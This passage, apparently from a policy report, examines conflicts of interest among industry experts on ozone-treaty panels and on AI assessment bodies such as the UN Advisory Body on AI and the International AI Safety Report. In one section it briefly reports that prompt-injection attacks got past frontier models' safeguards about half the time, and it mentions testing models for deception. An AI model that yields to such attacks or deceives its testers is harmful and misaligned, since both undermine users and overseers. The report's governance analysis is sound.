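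Counting members by employer misses many ties to industry, as it does for the IPCC's patent-holders. Six of the nine university members mention consulting for companies or receiving research money from them. Some of the self-employed members work mostly for UN agencies, but others have closer ties to industry than many employees do. Asbjørn Leth Vonsild, a Danish consultant, declares about $55,000 of shares in the component maker Danfoss and long-term contracts with Danfoss, Daikin and Chemours. Not everyone from a manufacturer is an engineer. The member from Danfoss leads public and industry affairs for one of its divisions, a job that includes advocacy.

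None of the committee's four co-chairs works for a manufacturer. Three are current or retired professors, and the fourth is a consultant whose travel costs are reimbursed by two industry associations. The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *TEAP Members* lists TEAP's co-chairs as an official of the US Environmental Protection Agency, an independent consultant and a professor of respiratory medicine. Co-chairs' independence from the manufacturers matters more than any ordinary member's, because co-chairs appoint committee members and rule on their conflicts of interest.

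Mary Koban writes in one of the more direct declarations, under the heading for proprietary interests, "I work for the Chemours Company which develops heat transfer fluid (refrigerants) alternatives." DuPont spun off Chemours, a chemical business, in 2015. Every declaration expires on 31 December, and members must file a new one each year.

The forms vary in quality. Koban's leaves blank the line on who pays for her participation. A Carrier executive declares owning no shares in any company with an interest in the work, then reports owning Carrier stock a few lines later. That declaration expired at the end of 2025 but was still on the page the following November. All the members state that they have withheld nothing. Nobody seems to check the forms very closely, but outsiders can spot the mistakes because the forms are public, unlike the IPCC's, which are confidential. The page doesn't record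 who has stepped aside from which topic, so readers can't tell what the committee did about the interests declared.

### CFCs and DuPont

The main evidence for admitting industry experts is the speed of the CFC phase-out. According to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat, experts had identified enough substitutes in every sector by 1992 for industrialised countries to almost completely stop using CFCs between 1995 and 1997. Many multinational companies were moving much faster than the treaty required. Gareau reports that most historians of the treaty think the committees played a leading part in this by solving technical problems with the alternatives, and that these historians see no problem with the number of industry experts on the committees.

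The halon committee couldn't agree at first on a full phase-out, because the substitutes were imperfect. But customers used only a small fraction of the halon they bought on serious fires, and large stocks already existed. By preventing needless releases and managing those stocks better, industrialised countries were able to stop production by 1993, before they stopped making CFCs and long before chemical substitutes were fully on the market. The solution depended on knowing how people used fire equipment.

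This evidence has weaknesses. The panels' own leaders wrote the 1999 synthesis, and people who had taken part in the treaty process wrote several of the histories. There was also no comparable phase-out without industry experts, so nobody can say how much time those experts saved. Companies that expected a ban had a strong reason to look for substitutes whether or not their engineers sat on a UN committee.

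DuPont, the largest American producer, is the best-known example of a company that changed its position. In 1981 it and the British producer ICI stopped research on alternatives because of the cost, and DuPont had a major role in an industry alliance on CFC policy. In 1985 scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Atmospheric scientists from the chemical industry were working with NASA scientists at the time, and Gareau thinks DuPont and the other producers would probably have accepted the treaty less easily if the discoveries had not persuaded their chief scientists. In 1988 DuPont publicly proposed to end its remaining CFC production by 2000.

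On this account, a company's own scientists can convince it of something that outsiders could not. But DuPont also stood to make money. In the year of its announcement it patented a way to make two HCFCs, and returns on the new chemicals were as much as ten times those on CFCs. Smaller competitors could not keep up, and the three smallest American producers had all been sold by 1989. Parson doubts that DuPont accepted the treaty for profit, while Gareau finds it difficult to see the 1988 proposal as motivated by anything else. The two explanations are compatible, since the scientists may have convinced management that a ban was coming and the patents may have made the ban easier to accept.

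The case provides little evidence about TEAP itself, because DuPont made its announcement a year before the panels existed. It better supports involving company scientists in research than giving them seats on an assessment.

### Methyl bromide

Farmers use methyl bromide to sterilise soil before planting crops such as strawberries and tomatoes. In 1991 the United States used about 25,000 tonnes, nearly 40% of the world total. After scientists identified it as a serious threat to ozone, the treaty's members added it to the list of controlled substances in 1992, and TEAP set up a committee on it in 1993.

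The methyl bromide committee included producers from the start, as the CFC committees did by then, but unlike the CFC producers, they had no substitutes to sell. In Gareau's account, which follows Parson's, manufacturers and many users fought to have the first report conclude that there were no alternatives, and members accused each other of bad faith. The 1994 report nevertheless found that less than 10% of methyl bromide use lacked a viable alternative, and manufacturers and many users then attacked it in public. A year later, most members thought a 50% cut was feasible by 2001, but dissenting views ranged from a cut of only a few percent to a complete phase-out.

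The people who ran the process told Parson that this was the obstruction they had feared from CFC producers in 1989 but never encountered after those producers joined. TEAP responded by recommending a smaller committee and proposing to consider whether an expert's company sold alternatives. The committee shrank from 65 members to 39 by 2004. The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Methyl Bromide Technical Options Committee* (2004) lists the kinds of organisation the members came from, which include fumigators but not manufacturers.

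Industrialised countries agreed in 1997 to stop using methyl bromide by 2005, with exemptions for "critical uses". A government that wanted an exemption had to nominate the use. The committee then checked whether alternatives were technically and economically feasible, TEAP recommended the exemption or said it was unable to, and the treaty's members decided. Committee members who had helped to prepare a nomination, or who had a financial or professional interest in the result, had to leave all discussion of it. They declared these interests on a separate form, which the co-chairs kept.

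Many people still distrusted the process. The Congressional Research Service (2004), which briefs American lawmakers, reported that producers and agricultural users were among the advisers on the studies governments had requested. Gareau writes that both sides used the committee's apparent lack of legitimacy as a political weapon. In 2004 governments ordered a review of the committee's membership, disclosure forms and how it evaluated nominations.

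But industry's influence on the committee doesn't explain the exemptions very well. In 1998 the committee reported that alternatives existed for 95% of uses and that no crop needed the chemical. In 2003 it found viable alternatives for every use in strawberry and tomato growing. The United States still obtained almost 10,000 tonnes for 2005, after warning that a refusal could undermine its support for the treaty. By 2009 it held more than 90% of the world's exemptions.

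To be exempted, a use of CFCs had to be critical for health, safety or the functioning of society, whereas for methyl bromide it was enough that going without would cause a "significant market disruption", as judged by the nominating government. The American case relied on work by economists and scientists at the University of California, Davis, which the California Strawberry Commission helped to fund. Growers therefore influenced the outcome without needing a seat on the committee.

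The committee seems to have held up fairly well under this pressure. At the treaty's 2004 meeting in Prague, American officials called its conclusions "arbitrary", according to the pesticide campaign group PANNA. David Doniger of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, praised the committee for "standing its ground". Governments accepted its recommendations but agreed to consider larger exemptions for 2006 at a later meeting. In Washington, the House Committee on Government Reform used the title of a hearing to ask whether the exemption process was serving American interests (*Methyl Bromide*, 2006).

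The methyl bromide dispute is therefore weaker evidence against industry experts than it first appears, but they did do harm. They made the early reports vaguer and slower to agree on, and they gave governments that disliked the later findings an excuse to ignore them. The recusal rule couldn't remove that excuse, because it applied only to particular nominations and the whole committee was distrusted.

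The treaty has survived the dispute. In November 2026 its members decided that the methyl bromide committee only needs to report every two years, and the UNEP Ozone Secretariat said that 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances had been phased out so far. Governments still use TEAP's work. At a negotiating session in July 2025, TEAP's latest report informed the discussions and its experts helped delegates with draft decisions, according to IISD, a think tank that covers UN meetings.

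### Which conditions hold for AI

CFC and methyl bromide producers sat on similar committees under the same treaty but behaved very differently, which suggests that rules on disclosure and recusal were not the main reason for the success with CFCs. Only some of the conditions behind that success are present in AI.

Competitors could check each other's claims when they sold different products. An expert whose company sold a new refrigerant had good reason to contradict one who called CFCs irreplaceable. The methyl bromide producers, from the United States, France and Israel, were also competitors, but they agreed with each other because they all sold the same thing. AI developers compete too, and the UN Scientific Panel includes employees of both Google DeepMind and Meta. Frontier developers may correct each other about whose model is safer while sharing an interest in how an assessment describes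 the dangers of frontier models in general. On those dangers, academics or companies that only buy AI would be a better check than a second developer.

CFC producers also had substitutes to sell, or expected to have them soon, so a ban on CFCs could increase their profits. Developers of general-purpose AI models can't replace their main product with one that does the same job without the risk. The nearest equivalent is a safeguard. A developer with a good defence against misuse might be glad to see an assessment call such defences effective, because governments could then require them of its competitors. Its employee would know a lot about whether the defence can be built, but would hardly be neutral about whether it is enough. If the question were whether companies should delay or withhold a powerful model, the developer would be in much the same position as a methyl bromide producer.

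Outsiders could test most claims about CFC substitutes. Any competent laboratory could check, for example, whether a refrigerator kept food cold with a new gas. Claims about methyl bromide were harder to test, because yields varied from one field to another and each side could point to its own trials. AI falls in between. Independent researchers can and often do test public models, but they usually can't test a model that a company hasn't released, or see how often a safeguard fails in everyday use. AI products also change faster than refrigerants, so a result may be out of date before anyone has repeated it.

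The treaty itself is the condition that AI most clearly lacks. By the time TEAP's committees met, governments had already agreed to cut CFCs, and trade restrictions made it costly for a country to stay outside the treaty. Companies no longer had much to gain from delay, and engineers could work on how to make the change. In Gareau's account, DuPont changed its policy only when it believed regulation was imminent. No treaty sets a date by which companies must stop selling a type of AI model, and the UN Scientific Panel has no agreed controls to review. Its members are still establishing how serious the risks are, which was the science panel's job under the Montreal Protocol. TEAP's record therefore supports using company engineers to judge whether a particular safeguard works and how soon others could adopt it. It offers much less support for having them help decide how dangerous their employers'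 products are.

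## Serving in a personal capacity on the UN Advisory Body on AI

The UN Advisory Body on AI, which advised on how countries should govern AI, included executives from Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. They joined "in their personal capacity", and the body's terms of reference do not mention conflicts of interest. The ozone treaty's panels also include company engineers, but require them to declare their interests and sometimes to stay out of a decision.

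### Who the members were

The UN Secretary-General's technology office took nominations for the advisory body until 31 August 2023. Its public call, the UN's *Multistakeholder Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence*, invited experts from industry as well as government, academia and civil society. The office had planned for up to 32 experts, according to the UN's *High-Level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence*. Secretary-General António Guterres chose 39 people from 33 countries, out of more than 2,000 nominations (UN). They included his technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, whose office supplied the secretariat.

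The UN's *Secretary-General's Advisory Body Members* (2023), the list issued at the launch on 26 October, shows five people from technology companies.

| Member | Employer | Post in October 2023 | Kind of job |
|---|---|---|---|
| James Manyika (co-chair) | Google-Alphabet | Senior vice president; president for research, technology and society | Executive |
| Mira Murati | OpenAI | Chief technology officer | Executive |
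| Natasha Crampton | Microsoft | Chief responsible AI officer | Executive |
| Hiroaki Kitano | Sony | Chief technology officer | Executive and scientist |
| Nazneen Rajani | Hugging Face | Lead researcher | Scientist |

Only Rajani's job, at Hugging Face, was mainly research. The company runs a website where developers share AI models, many of them free to download. Kitano, who also became Japan's nominee to the AI Safety Report, has researched AI and biology for decades. Crampton trained as a lawyer. According to the UN's *Members of the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence*, her office at Microsoft sets the company's approach to responsible AI and contributes to the discussion about new laws. Her work for the UN was therefore close to her job at Microsoft.

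The five made up about an eighth of the body, and some other members had business interests too. Ian Bremmer founded Eurasia Group, a consulting firm that advises on political risk. The UN listed Jaan Tallinn only as co-founder of a Cambridge research centre on threats to human survival. He is also a technology investor and, according to Anthropic, led its $124 million funding round in 2021. The UN's lists give members' posts but not their shareholdings, so they don't show Tallinn's investment.

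### What the phrase covers

On this subject, the terms of reference state only that members "will serve in their personal capacity". The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI's *Interim Report* (December 2023) adds a disclaimer, which the final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (September 2024), repeats almost word for word. The disclaimer states that members took part as individuals and did not represent their organisations. It describes the text as a "majority consensus", so no member has to endorse every point, and adds that the wording does not imply endorsement by any member's employer.

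This arrangement frees members from their employers' formal control. Manyika could support a recommendation that Google disliked without clearing it with Google. Unlike the ozone panels' terms, these terms don't expressly forbid members to take instructions, but serving in a "personal capacity" normally means that they may not. The disclaimer also protects the employers, because nobody can quote the report as proof that OpenAI or Microsoft agreed to anything in it.

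Serving in a personal capacity did not change the rest of a member's job. Members kept their salaries, and senior people at technology companies commonly receive part of their pay in shares, whose value can depend on how governments treat the company's products. Officers of American companies also generally owe them a legal duty of loyalty. This duty doesn't oblige officers to argue the company's case in every forum, but it makes campaigning for a rule that would hurt the company awkward. Murati's position was more complicated because a non-profit controlled OpenAI. Members may also worry that embarrassing their company at the UN could keep them from being promoted, even if nobody told them what to say.

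Serving in a personal capacity is therefore a poor substitute for a conflict-of-interest rule. Such rules matter most for people who serve as individuals. An audience can discount what a company's delegate says because everyone expects the delegate to favour the company. Someone who speaks as an independent expert asks for more trust, so the audience has more reason to want to know about any company shares they own.

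The disclaimer also makes disagreement hard to see. TEAP and the AI Safety Report both allow for dissent, but the UN Advisory Body's terms of reference did not. A member who rejected a recommendation could only rely on the general statement that not everyone agreed with everything. Readers can't tell whether the company members objected to anything, or to the same things.

### Interests and money

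The terms of reference, about a page long, require balance by gender, age, region and expertise but include nothing on disclosure or recusal. The call for nominations included no request for a declaration of interests either. The UN published the members' names, posts and biographies. It may have collected declarations privately, but the terms didn't assign anyone to review them.

One clause favoured companies by requiring the body to "fully respect" the "national, regional, and industry prerogatives in the governance of artificial intelligence". It is unclear what prerogatives an industry has in governing itself, but the clause applied to all 39 members and could have mattered more than the five seats.

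The members knew that conflicts of interest were a general problem and wrote about them in the institutions and research of others. In the interim report, they wrote that efforts to govern AI internationally must earn people's trust, "including by preventing conflicts of interest". In the final report, they wanted institutions to engage stakeholders "without being captured by them", and noted concerns that financial interests may unduly drive research at private companies.

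Donors funded the work outside the UN's regular budget. The UN's *Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a funding application, requested $357,581 from a UN fund for digital cooperation for the twelve months from November 2023. Most of the money, up to $264,263, was for bringing members to New York for a two-day meeting in December. Another $63,317 was for drafting the interim report, including consultants to do research and help write it. The budget has no line for members' fees, so employers presumably kept paying the members who had jobs.

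The application doesn't name the donors, but it gives them a role in a group that would meet every three months to hear updates and offer "strategic and technical advice" on the project. That isn't the same as a say in the findings, but it would be useful to know whether any AI company was in the group. The application also lists ten risks to the project. It rates the risk of taking money from sources "not aligned with UN values" as very high, but doesn't list the members' own interests as a risk.

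### How company members took part in the drafting

At a press event in Davos in January 2024, Manyika said that members had held about 400 meetings in just over two months to produce the interim report, according to the UN's transcript. They divided into five working groups, on opportunities, risks, interoperability, norms and values, and international institutions. Company members served on the same terms as the other members. The terms required every stakeholder group to have a place on the executive committee. Manyika chaired the body with Carme Artigas, Spain's secretary of state for AI at the time of the launch. Bremmer and Marietje Schaake, a policy director at Stanford University, were co-rapporteurs, a role that usually involves compiling a group's text.

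Google's work features quite heavily in the passages on AI's benefits, though outsiders cannot tell which members wrote them. In the final report, a box on the economy cites a *Foreign Affairs* article that Manyika co-wrote. A box on science cites five works, three of them from Google DeepMind, including two on AlphaFold, its system for predicting protein shapes. The interim report's examples of benefits include flood warnings in over 80 countries and plasma control in nuclear fusion, both of which Google or DeepMind had worked on.

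This doesn't prove favouritism. A group with no ties to Google would probably also have chosen AlphaFold, which won two of its creators a share of a Nobel Prize a month after the final report came out. But the case resembles the complaint about Sven Teske, the Greenpeace author who helped the IPCC assess his own scenario. The terms of reference assigned nobody to check whether too many of the success stories came from the co-chair's company.

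Other passages conflict with what a large AI company would want. The final report describes compliance as voluntary, and the members write that they cannot leave AI to "the whims of markets alone". They hope for many small and medium-sized models rather than ever larger ones built by fewer and fewer corporations. That preference goes against the business of OpenAI and Google, which suggests that their executives didn't control the text. But it suits Hugging Face, so it doesn't show that company interests were absent.

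Between the two reports, the members also heard from people outside the body through more than 250 written submissions and 18 expert sessions, which they called "deep dives", with over 500 participants.

### The survey of experts

The body asked Gill's office to survey experts on AI risk, and 348 people from 68 countries replied between 13 and 25 May 2024. Of these, 71% were concerned or very concerned that harms from AI would become substantially more serious or widespread in the next 18 months. 74% expected technical change to speed up, and 89% expected adoption to speed up. The table lists the six harms that worried them most.

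| Harm | Concerned or very concerned |
|---|---|
| Damage to the reliability of information | 78% |
| States' use of AI in armed conflict | 75% |
| Inequality from control over AI | 74% |
| Malicious use by non-state groups | 72% |
| Discrimination, particularly against marginalised groups | 67% |
| States' use of AI to harm individuals | 65% |

Fewer than half were concerned about AI systems taking unintended actions on their own, or about unintended interactions between systems.

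The office compiled the invitation list from its own and the body's contacts, then added people the first respondents suggested. Respondents were split almost evenly between Western countries (175) and other countries (173), but they came from a network the UN could reach, so the percentages shouldn't be read as the views of AI experts in general.

Like the members, respondents took part in a personal capacity. About 29% reported a private-sector affiliation, judging by the shares published for the two groups of countries. The office broke down the answers by region, gender, age and expertise, but not by employer, so the survey can't show whether company staff worried less. The closest comparison is between the 127 respondents with expertise in training or developing AI, many of whom may work at universities, and everyone else. The two groups' overall concern was almost the same, averaging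 3.95 and 4.00 on a five-point scale, although the developers worried less about most of the individual harms.

The choice of respondents made some difference. People from outside the West averaged 3.83 on companies deliberately using AI in ways that harm their customers, while Westerners averaged 3.54. A second survey, in August 2024, asked only about AI's possible benefits. Over 1,000 people were invited, and 121 replied.

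### Two hard cases

Murati advised on rules for her employer's product while she was chief technology officer of OpenAI. The terms of reference allowed the body to make detailed recommendations for a new international AI agency. In the final report, the members outlined what one might do, including monitoring dangerous systems, investigating incidents and verifying that international obligations were being met, but they decided not to recommend one for the time being. Such an agency could have affected OpenAI far more than most of what they did recommend, such as a policy dialogue, a network for training officials and a small UN office for AI.

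Murati probably knew better than almost anyone else on the body what an inspector could learn from examining a model and how disruptive an inspection would be. She also had an obvious stake in whether inspections happened. Because she served in a personal capacity, she didn't need to ask OpenAI for its position, but that offers little protection when a member is senior enough to help set the position. Under the ozone panels' rules, her colleagues could have questioned her about inspections and then made the decision without her.

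There is no evidence that company members blocked the creation of an international AI agency, but outsiders have no way to check whether they did. The final report gives practical reasons for caution, including that AI is much harder to define and track than nuclear material. It is also unclear what OpenAI would have wanted, since its leaders had suggested in May 2023 that the world would probably need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency for the most advanced AI.

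Company members' interests also differed on some questions. One aim of the body's proposed global framework for AI training data was to promote fair compensation for the people the data come from. OpenAI needs large amounts of data, while Sony owns music and films that AI developers would like to use. The two companies' chief technology officers might have checked each other's influence on this subject, but probably not on whether AI companies in general needed stricter oversight.

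The second case is a member who changes jobs. A member serving in a personal capacity keeps the seat, so the body doesn't lose an expert whenever someone leaves an employer. When Rajani left Hugging Face and founded Collinear AI, the UN changed her title on its list and kept her as a member. But as a founder she probably owned a large part of the new company, so her financial interest in AI policy may well have grown. The UN Advisory Body's terms, unlike TEAP's, didn't require members to report such a change.

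In September 2024, within days of the final report's publication, Murati announced that she was leaving OpenAI, but the UN's later list still gives her old post. Even an up-to-date list would not show whether a member was looking for a new job or raising money for a new company.

Members from government had similar difficulties. Manyika told the reporters in Davos that Artigas, who had by then left the Spanish government, had been leading negotiations in the EU. The United Arab Emirates' minister for AI was also a member. It is hard to see how a serving minister can advise on AI governance as a private individual, and even harder to see how other governments would believe that the advice was personal.

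### Criticism and defence

Criticism at the time was mostly about how the UN chose the members. Global Partners Digital's *High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a letter signed by 28 civil society groups, objected that three weeks was too short for nominations and that the UN had promised to judge nominees on their "suitability" without explaining what that meant. The letter asked the UN to publish the nominations and guarantee places for civil society, but did not object to company members. SiliconANGLE's *UN forms AI advisory board as model governance moves up the tech* (2023) named the executives from OpenAI, Google and Microsoft without suggesting that their presence was a problem.

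The missing criteria also matter for the company seats, because without them nobody outside the UN could tell whether it had picked an executive for her expertise or her employer.

Guterres defended the body's mixed membership in Davos. He said he had insisted on real diversity with "no exclusion" and had given the members no instructions. He was surprised by how much they agreed on, and attributed it to people arguing from their own ideas instead of an organisation's interests. Manyika said the debates had never felt politicised, and the clearest division he recalled was between richer and poorer countries. Kitano described the report as the view of independent individuals. These accounts are limited evidence because they come from the organiser and two company members at a press event. Guterres had also dealt with the group only twice, and he was answering a question about China, not about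 companies.

A better defence is that the body gave policy advice. Who should pay to spread AI to poorer countries is partly a question of fairness, and the people who would have to pay have a reasonable claim to be heard. The body estimated that this would cost $350 million to $1 billion a year, including in-kind contributions from companies. Executives could say whether companies were likely to contribute.

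But this defence is hard to reconcile with personal capacity. If Manyika was there so that the UN could hear from Google, he was close to being its representative, and readers should treat his views accordingly. If he was there as an individual, his agreement committed Google to nothing, and the UN might have found someone with similar knowledge who was not paid by Google. The terms of reference contained the same tension, with members who represented nobody and an executive committee on which all stakeholder groups "will be represented".

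For policy advice this confusion probably did little harm, since governments could see where the members worked and could ignore their advice. However, the body recommended the same formula for the proposed scientific panel that became the UN Scientific Panel. The panel's members have to judge evidence, and a company's stake in the answer does not entitle it to a say in what the evidence shows.

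## Separating writers from reviewers in the International AI Safety Report

The UN Advisory Body included company executives as members and relied on them to act as individuals. By contrast, none of the AI Safety Report's listed writers works for a frontier developer, but the developers' staff can comment on a draft, and the writers may accept or ignore their comments.

### The rules of February 2024

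The UK government published the report's principles and procedures on 1 February 2024, three months after the Bletchley summit. *International expertise to drive International AI Safety Report*, its press release that day, describes them as inspired by good practice at bodies such as the IPCC. Under the rules, which run to 33 short paragraphs, the chair, Yoshua Bengio, makes the final decisions on the scope, the writers and the text. The government nominees on the Expert Advisory Panel should meet at least twice during the preparation of each report and see a near-final version, and they can have an objection printed in the report.

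The rules don't mention company reviewers. They also don't bar company employees from writing, since they only call for the chair to choose people "from a range of backgrounds". Keeping developers' employees off the writing team is therefore the chair's practice, which a later chair could drop without changing the rules.

The rules cover contributors' interests in half a sentence, which calls for transparency about "the interests of those contributing to outputs". Unlike the IPCC's policy, they don't define a conflict of interest, provide a disclosure form, set up a committee or specify when someone should step aside.

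None of the three editions prints declarations of interests. Each lists contributors' names and affiliations. The secretariat may have asked for declarations privately, but there is no public sign that it did. For a company's employee the affiliation is the most important fact, so the lists partly meet the principle, but they don't cover shares, grants, consultancies or past jobs. The rules applied only to the two versions of the first report and called for a review before any later report. The log on the UK government's page for the *International AI Safety Report*, as of July 2025, records a new list of nominees but no new rules.

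### Who has held which role

Companies had no formal part in the interim edition of May 2024. Bengio (2024) wrote in *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, "We intentionally excluded input from private sector representatives to avoid conflicts of interest." He also called companies the main driver of recent advances and invited them to submit evidence for the next edition. By January 2025, 14 companies were reviewing the text.

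The table classifies contributors by the affiliations printed in each edition. It counts the scientific lead and lead writers of the first two editions as writers.

| Role and employer | May 2024 | January 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writers | 17 | 30 | 33 |
| – university or research institute | 11 | 20 | 18 |
| – think tank, non-profit or other specialist group | 6 | 9 | 12 |
| – independent | 0 | 1 | 2 |
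| – government agency | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| – frontier developer | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Senior advisers | 26 | 32 | 24 |
| Nominees of states and international organisations | 32 | 33 | 32 |
| – employed by a company | 3 | 3 | Names not printed |
| Companies listed as reviewers | 0 | 14 | 18 |

Universities and research institutes employed two-thirds of the writers in January 2025 and 55% a year later. The specialist groups, which include Epoch AI, SaferAI and Apollo Research, have doubled their writers since the interim edition. Many of these groups work only on AI, and some have developers as clients.

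The senior advisers include no current employees of frontier developers either. The January 2025 *International AI Safety Report* lists Olubayo Adekanmbi with a note that he contributed before joining EqualyzAI, and Pascale Fung has a similar note. Neither is on the 2026 list. The notes suggest that Bengio's team saw a company job as incompatible with advising, though the rules don't require this.

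OpenAI was not among the company reviewers of the first full edition, in January 2025, but it reviewed the second, in 2026, alongside Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. Zhipu, a Chinese developer, reviewed the first but not the second. The acknowledgements name the companies but not the people who wrote their comments, so a reader can't tell whether Microsoft's comments came from a safety researcher or from its lobbyists.

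Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) also thank 71 "informal reviewers", this time naming the people but not their employers. The list includes James Manyika of Google, who had co-chaired the UN Advisory Body, Allan Dafoe of Google DeepMind and Kush Varshney of IBM. A reader who didn't recognise the names would take them for independent experts. A smaller oddity is that the 30 civil society reviewers include NASSCOM, the trade association of India's software industry.

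The separation applies only to companies. In 2026 the Carnegie Endowment, the Centre for the Governance of AI, SaferAI, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and the Alan Turing Institute each had a staff member among the writers and also reviewed the draft as an organisation. That is less worrying than a developer doing the same, because these groups don't sell the models. But they have views on policy, and some publish research that the writers have to assess.

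### Japan's nominee from Sony

Company employees can also take part in the report as government nominees. In the first two editions, three of the nominees worked for companies, none of which is a frontier developer. Japan nominated Hiroaki Kitano, Sony's chief technology officer. The Philippines nominated Dominic Ligot of the data firm CirroLytix, and Mexico nominated José Ramón López Portillo, whose affiliation was Q Element in 2024 and LobsterTel in 2025.

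Their presence is hard to reconcile with Bengio's statement that he had kept the private sector out of the interim edition. In his foreword to that edition, he thanks the nominees for shaping the scope and commenting on the full draft. He presumably saw Kitano as speaking for Japan, and the rules call the nominees "representatives" of their nations. But the OECD's expert directory classifies him under "Business" on its page *Hiroaki Kitano*.

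Japan had reasons to choose Kitano that were unrelated to Sony's products. He had his research record and, according to the World Economic Forum's *Hiroaki Kitano*, a seat on Japan's AI Strategy Council. But a nominee has more influence than a company reviewer. Bengio and the secretariat have to seek consensus with the nominees, who can insist on a printed objection if that fails. They don't have to seek consensus with a reviewer such as OpenAI, which can't insist on a printed objection either, but the rules would not stop a government from nominating an OpenAI employee.

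Copyright is one subject where this could matter. The January 2025 edition has a section on the risk that AI infringes copyright, and Sony owns a great deal of music and film. Under the ozone panels' rules, Kitano's colleagues could have asked him to stay out of that section, but the AI Safety Report has no such procedure. There is no evidence that he tried to change the section. The 2026 edition dropped the subject when Bengio narrowed the report's scope.

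Kitano was still Japan's nominee and Sony's technology chief on the *International AI Safety Report* panel list of 4 July 2025. He seems to have changed jobs within Sony since then, because the *Council Members* list of the STS forum, a Japanese science-policy organization, gives his title as Chief Technology Fellow. The 2026 edition counts Japan among the nominating countries but refers readers to a website for the nominees' names. Ligot's seat and Australia's were vacant in July 2025, and Australia later named Liming Zhu of its national science agency. The United States is missing from the 2026 list of countries.

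### What happens to a comment

The 2026 edition had two stages of review. Outside specialists read early drafts, and then government nominees, senior advisers, and company and civil society reviewers received a consolidated draft. The writers, chapter leads, lead writers and Bengio considered the comments and used them "where appropriate".

In 2026, the secretariat, which collates the nominees' comments, had nine people from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and five from Mila, the Quebec research institute that Bengio founded. The rules include no procedure for companies' comments, and it is unclear whether companies see each other's comments or get a reply. If two writers disagree about a comment, Bengio decides in the last resort, but it is unclear who decides before that. The AI Safety Report lists nobody in a role like that of the IPCC's review editors.

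The report's editions don't include the reviewers' comments or the writers' replies, and the rules don't require anyone to publish them, except that nominees have the right to a printed objection. Ireland's nominee, Ciarán Seoighe, used that right in 2024. Besides complaining about tone, he asked for more on the societal effects of generative AI and called the absence of human rights assessments a significant omission. Neither of the later editions has a section for differing views. Everyone may have agreed, or Bengio may have settled the disagreements privately.

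Once a report is final, the IPCC puts the earlier drafts on its website, along with the reviewers' comments and the authors' responses. The physical science volume of its Sixth Assessment Report alone received 78,007 comments. Anyone who suspects that an oil company's reviewer weakened a paragraph can look up what the reviewer asked for and how the authors responded. The IPCC is secretive about authors' interests, but it is much more open than the AI Safety Report about its review process.

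Publication also puts some pressure on everyone involved to behave well. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025), which proposes that the machine-learning conference run its own assessments, argues that the IPCC's prestige helps deter misconduct because people who misbehave damage their reputations. That deterrent is stronger when other people can read what a reviewer wrote.

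Without the comments, readers have to rely on assurances. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) states that there was "no industry or government influence over the content" of the first full edition. The same page adds that the review brought valuable input from industry leaders and that the writers included feedback where needed. In his foreword, Bengio credits reviewers from industry and civil society with making the report more comprehensive. Since this feedback was a useful form of influence, the government probably meant that companies had no control over the content, which is easier to believe.

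One reasonable argument for some secrecy is that a company might explain in confidence why a test result is misleading, and might stop if its competitors could read the explanation. Publishing the comments after the report is out, with trade secrets removed, would address most of this concern. It would add work for the secretariat, but the AI Safety Report has a few dozen reviewing organisations, and the IPCC handles tens of thousands of comments on a single volume.

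### A company objects to a passage about its model

Bengio's team also publishes shorter updates to the *International AI Safety Report* between editions. The November 2025 update includes a chart of how often "prompt injection" attacks, inputs designed to get around a model's safeguards, succeeded against models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. With ten attempts, attackers succeeded about half the time. The chart uses figures that Anthropic had published (how far an assessment can rely on such figures is a separate problem).

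Suppose Meta thought the result for its Llama model was unfair. If it could show that a number was wrong, the writers would have good reason to correct it, and readers would be better off. Correcting such errors is the main benefit of letting companies review the report.

Meta might instead accept the number but want a milder sentence about what it means. In this case the separation works as it should, because the writers could refuse and Meta would have no vote, no appeal and no right to a printed objection. A Meta employee on the writing team would have a much stronger position, because they could draft the sentence themselves and defend it through months of meetings with colleagues who would rather avoid conflict.

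The case is hardest if Meta replies that its own unpublished tests show the safeguards working better. Meta could be right, but the rules require the writers to be open about their sources and to cite only high-quality ones, so they should probably leave the claim out or report that the company disputes the result. If they softened the sentence instead, outsiders wouldn't know, because neither Meta's comment nor the writers' reply would be public.

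Companies also have unequal access to the review. The November 2025 update thanks three individuals for comments and lists no company reviewers, so Meta may not have seen the chart before publication. xAI, whose Grok-4 model is on the chart, does not appear among the reviewers of either full edition. If only some developers review a draft, they will mostly catch the errors that make their own products look bad.

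### Writers with indirect ties

The separation depends on a writer's current employer, so it doesn't cover other links to developers. Two writers of the January 2025 edition, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho, were from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Epoch created FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics. OpenAI paid for the test and had access to a large share of the problems and solutions, but Epoch did not disclose this arrangement until December 2024.

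After the writing period ended on 5 December, OpenAI announced results for its new model o3. Bengio added a note about them at the front of the report, with a chart that included o3's FrontierMath scores. Epoch, which had two writers on the report, had made the FrontierMath test for OpenAI. The chart's caption credits Epoch for the test but doesn't mention who paid for it.

This doesn't mean the note was wrong. Bengio wrote it in his own name, the chart showed three other tests, and he warned that there was no public information about what o3 could do in the real world. There is also no evidence that either writer was involved in the note. But a published one-line declaration of Epoch's funding would have let readers judge the chart for themselves.

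The 2026 edition raises a similar question because one of its writers, Charlotte Stix, works at Apollo Research. Apollo tests models for signs of deception, and has tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic before release. People like Stix know far more than most academics about how such tests work. But their employers may also need developers' goodwill, since an outside group can test an unreleased model only if the developer gives it access. This gives a writer some reason to be polite about developers even when they don't pay the writer's employer.

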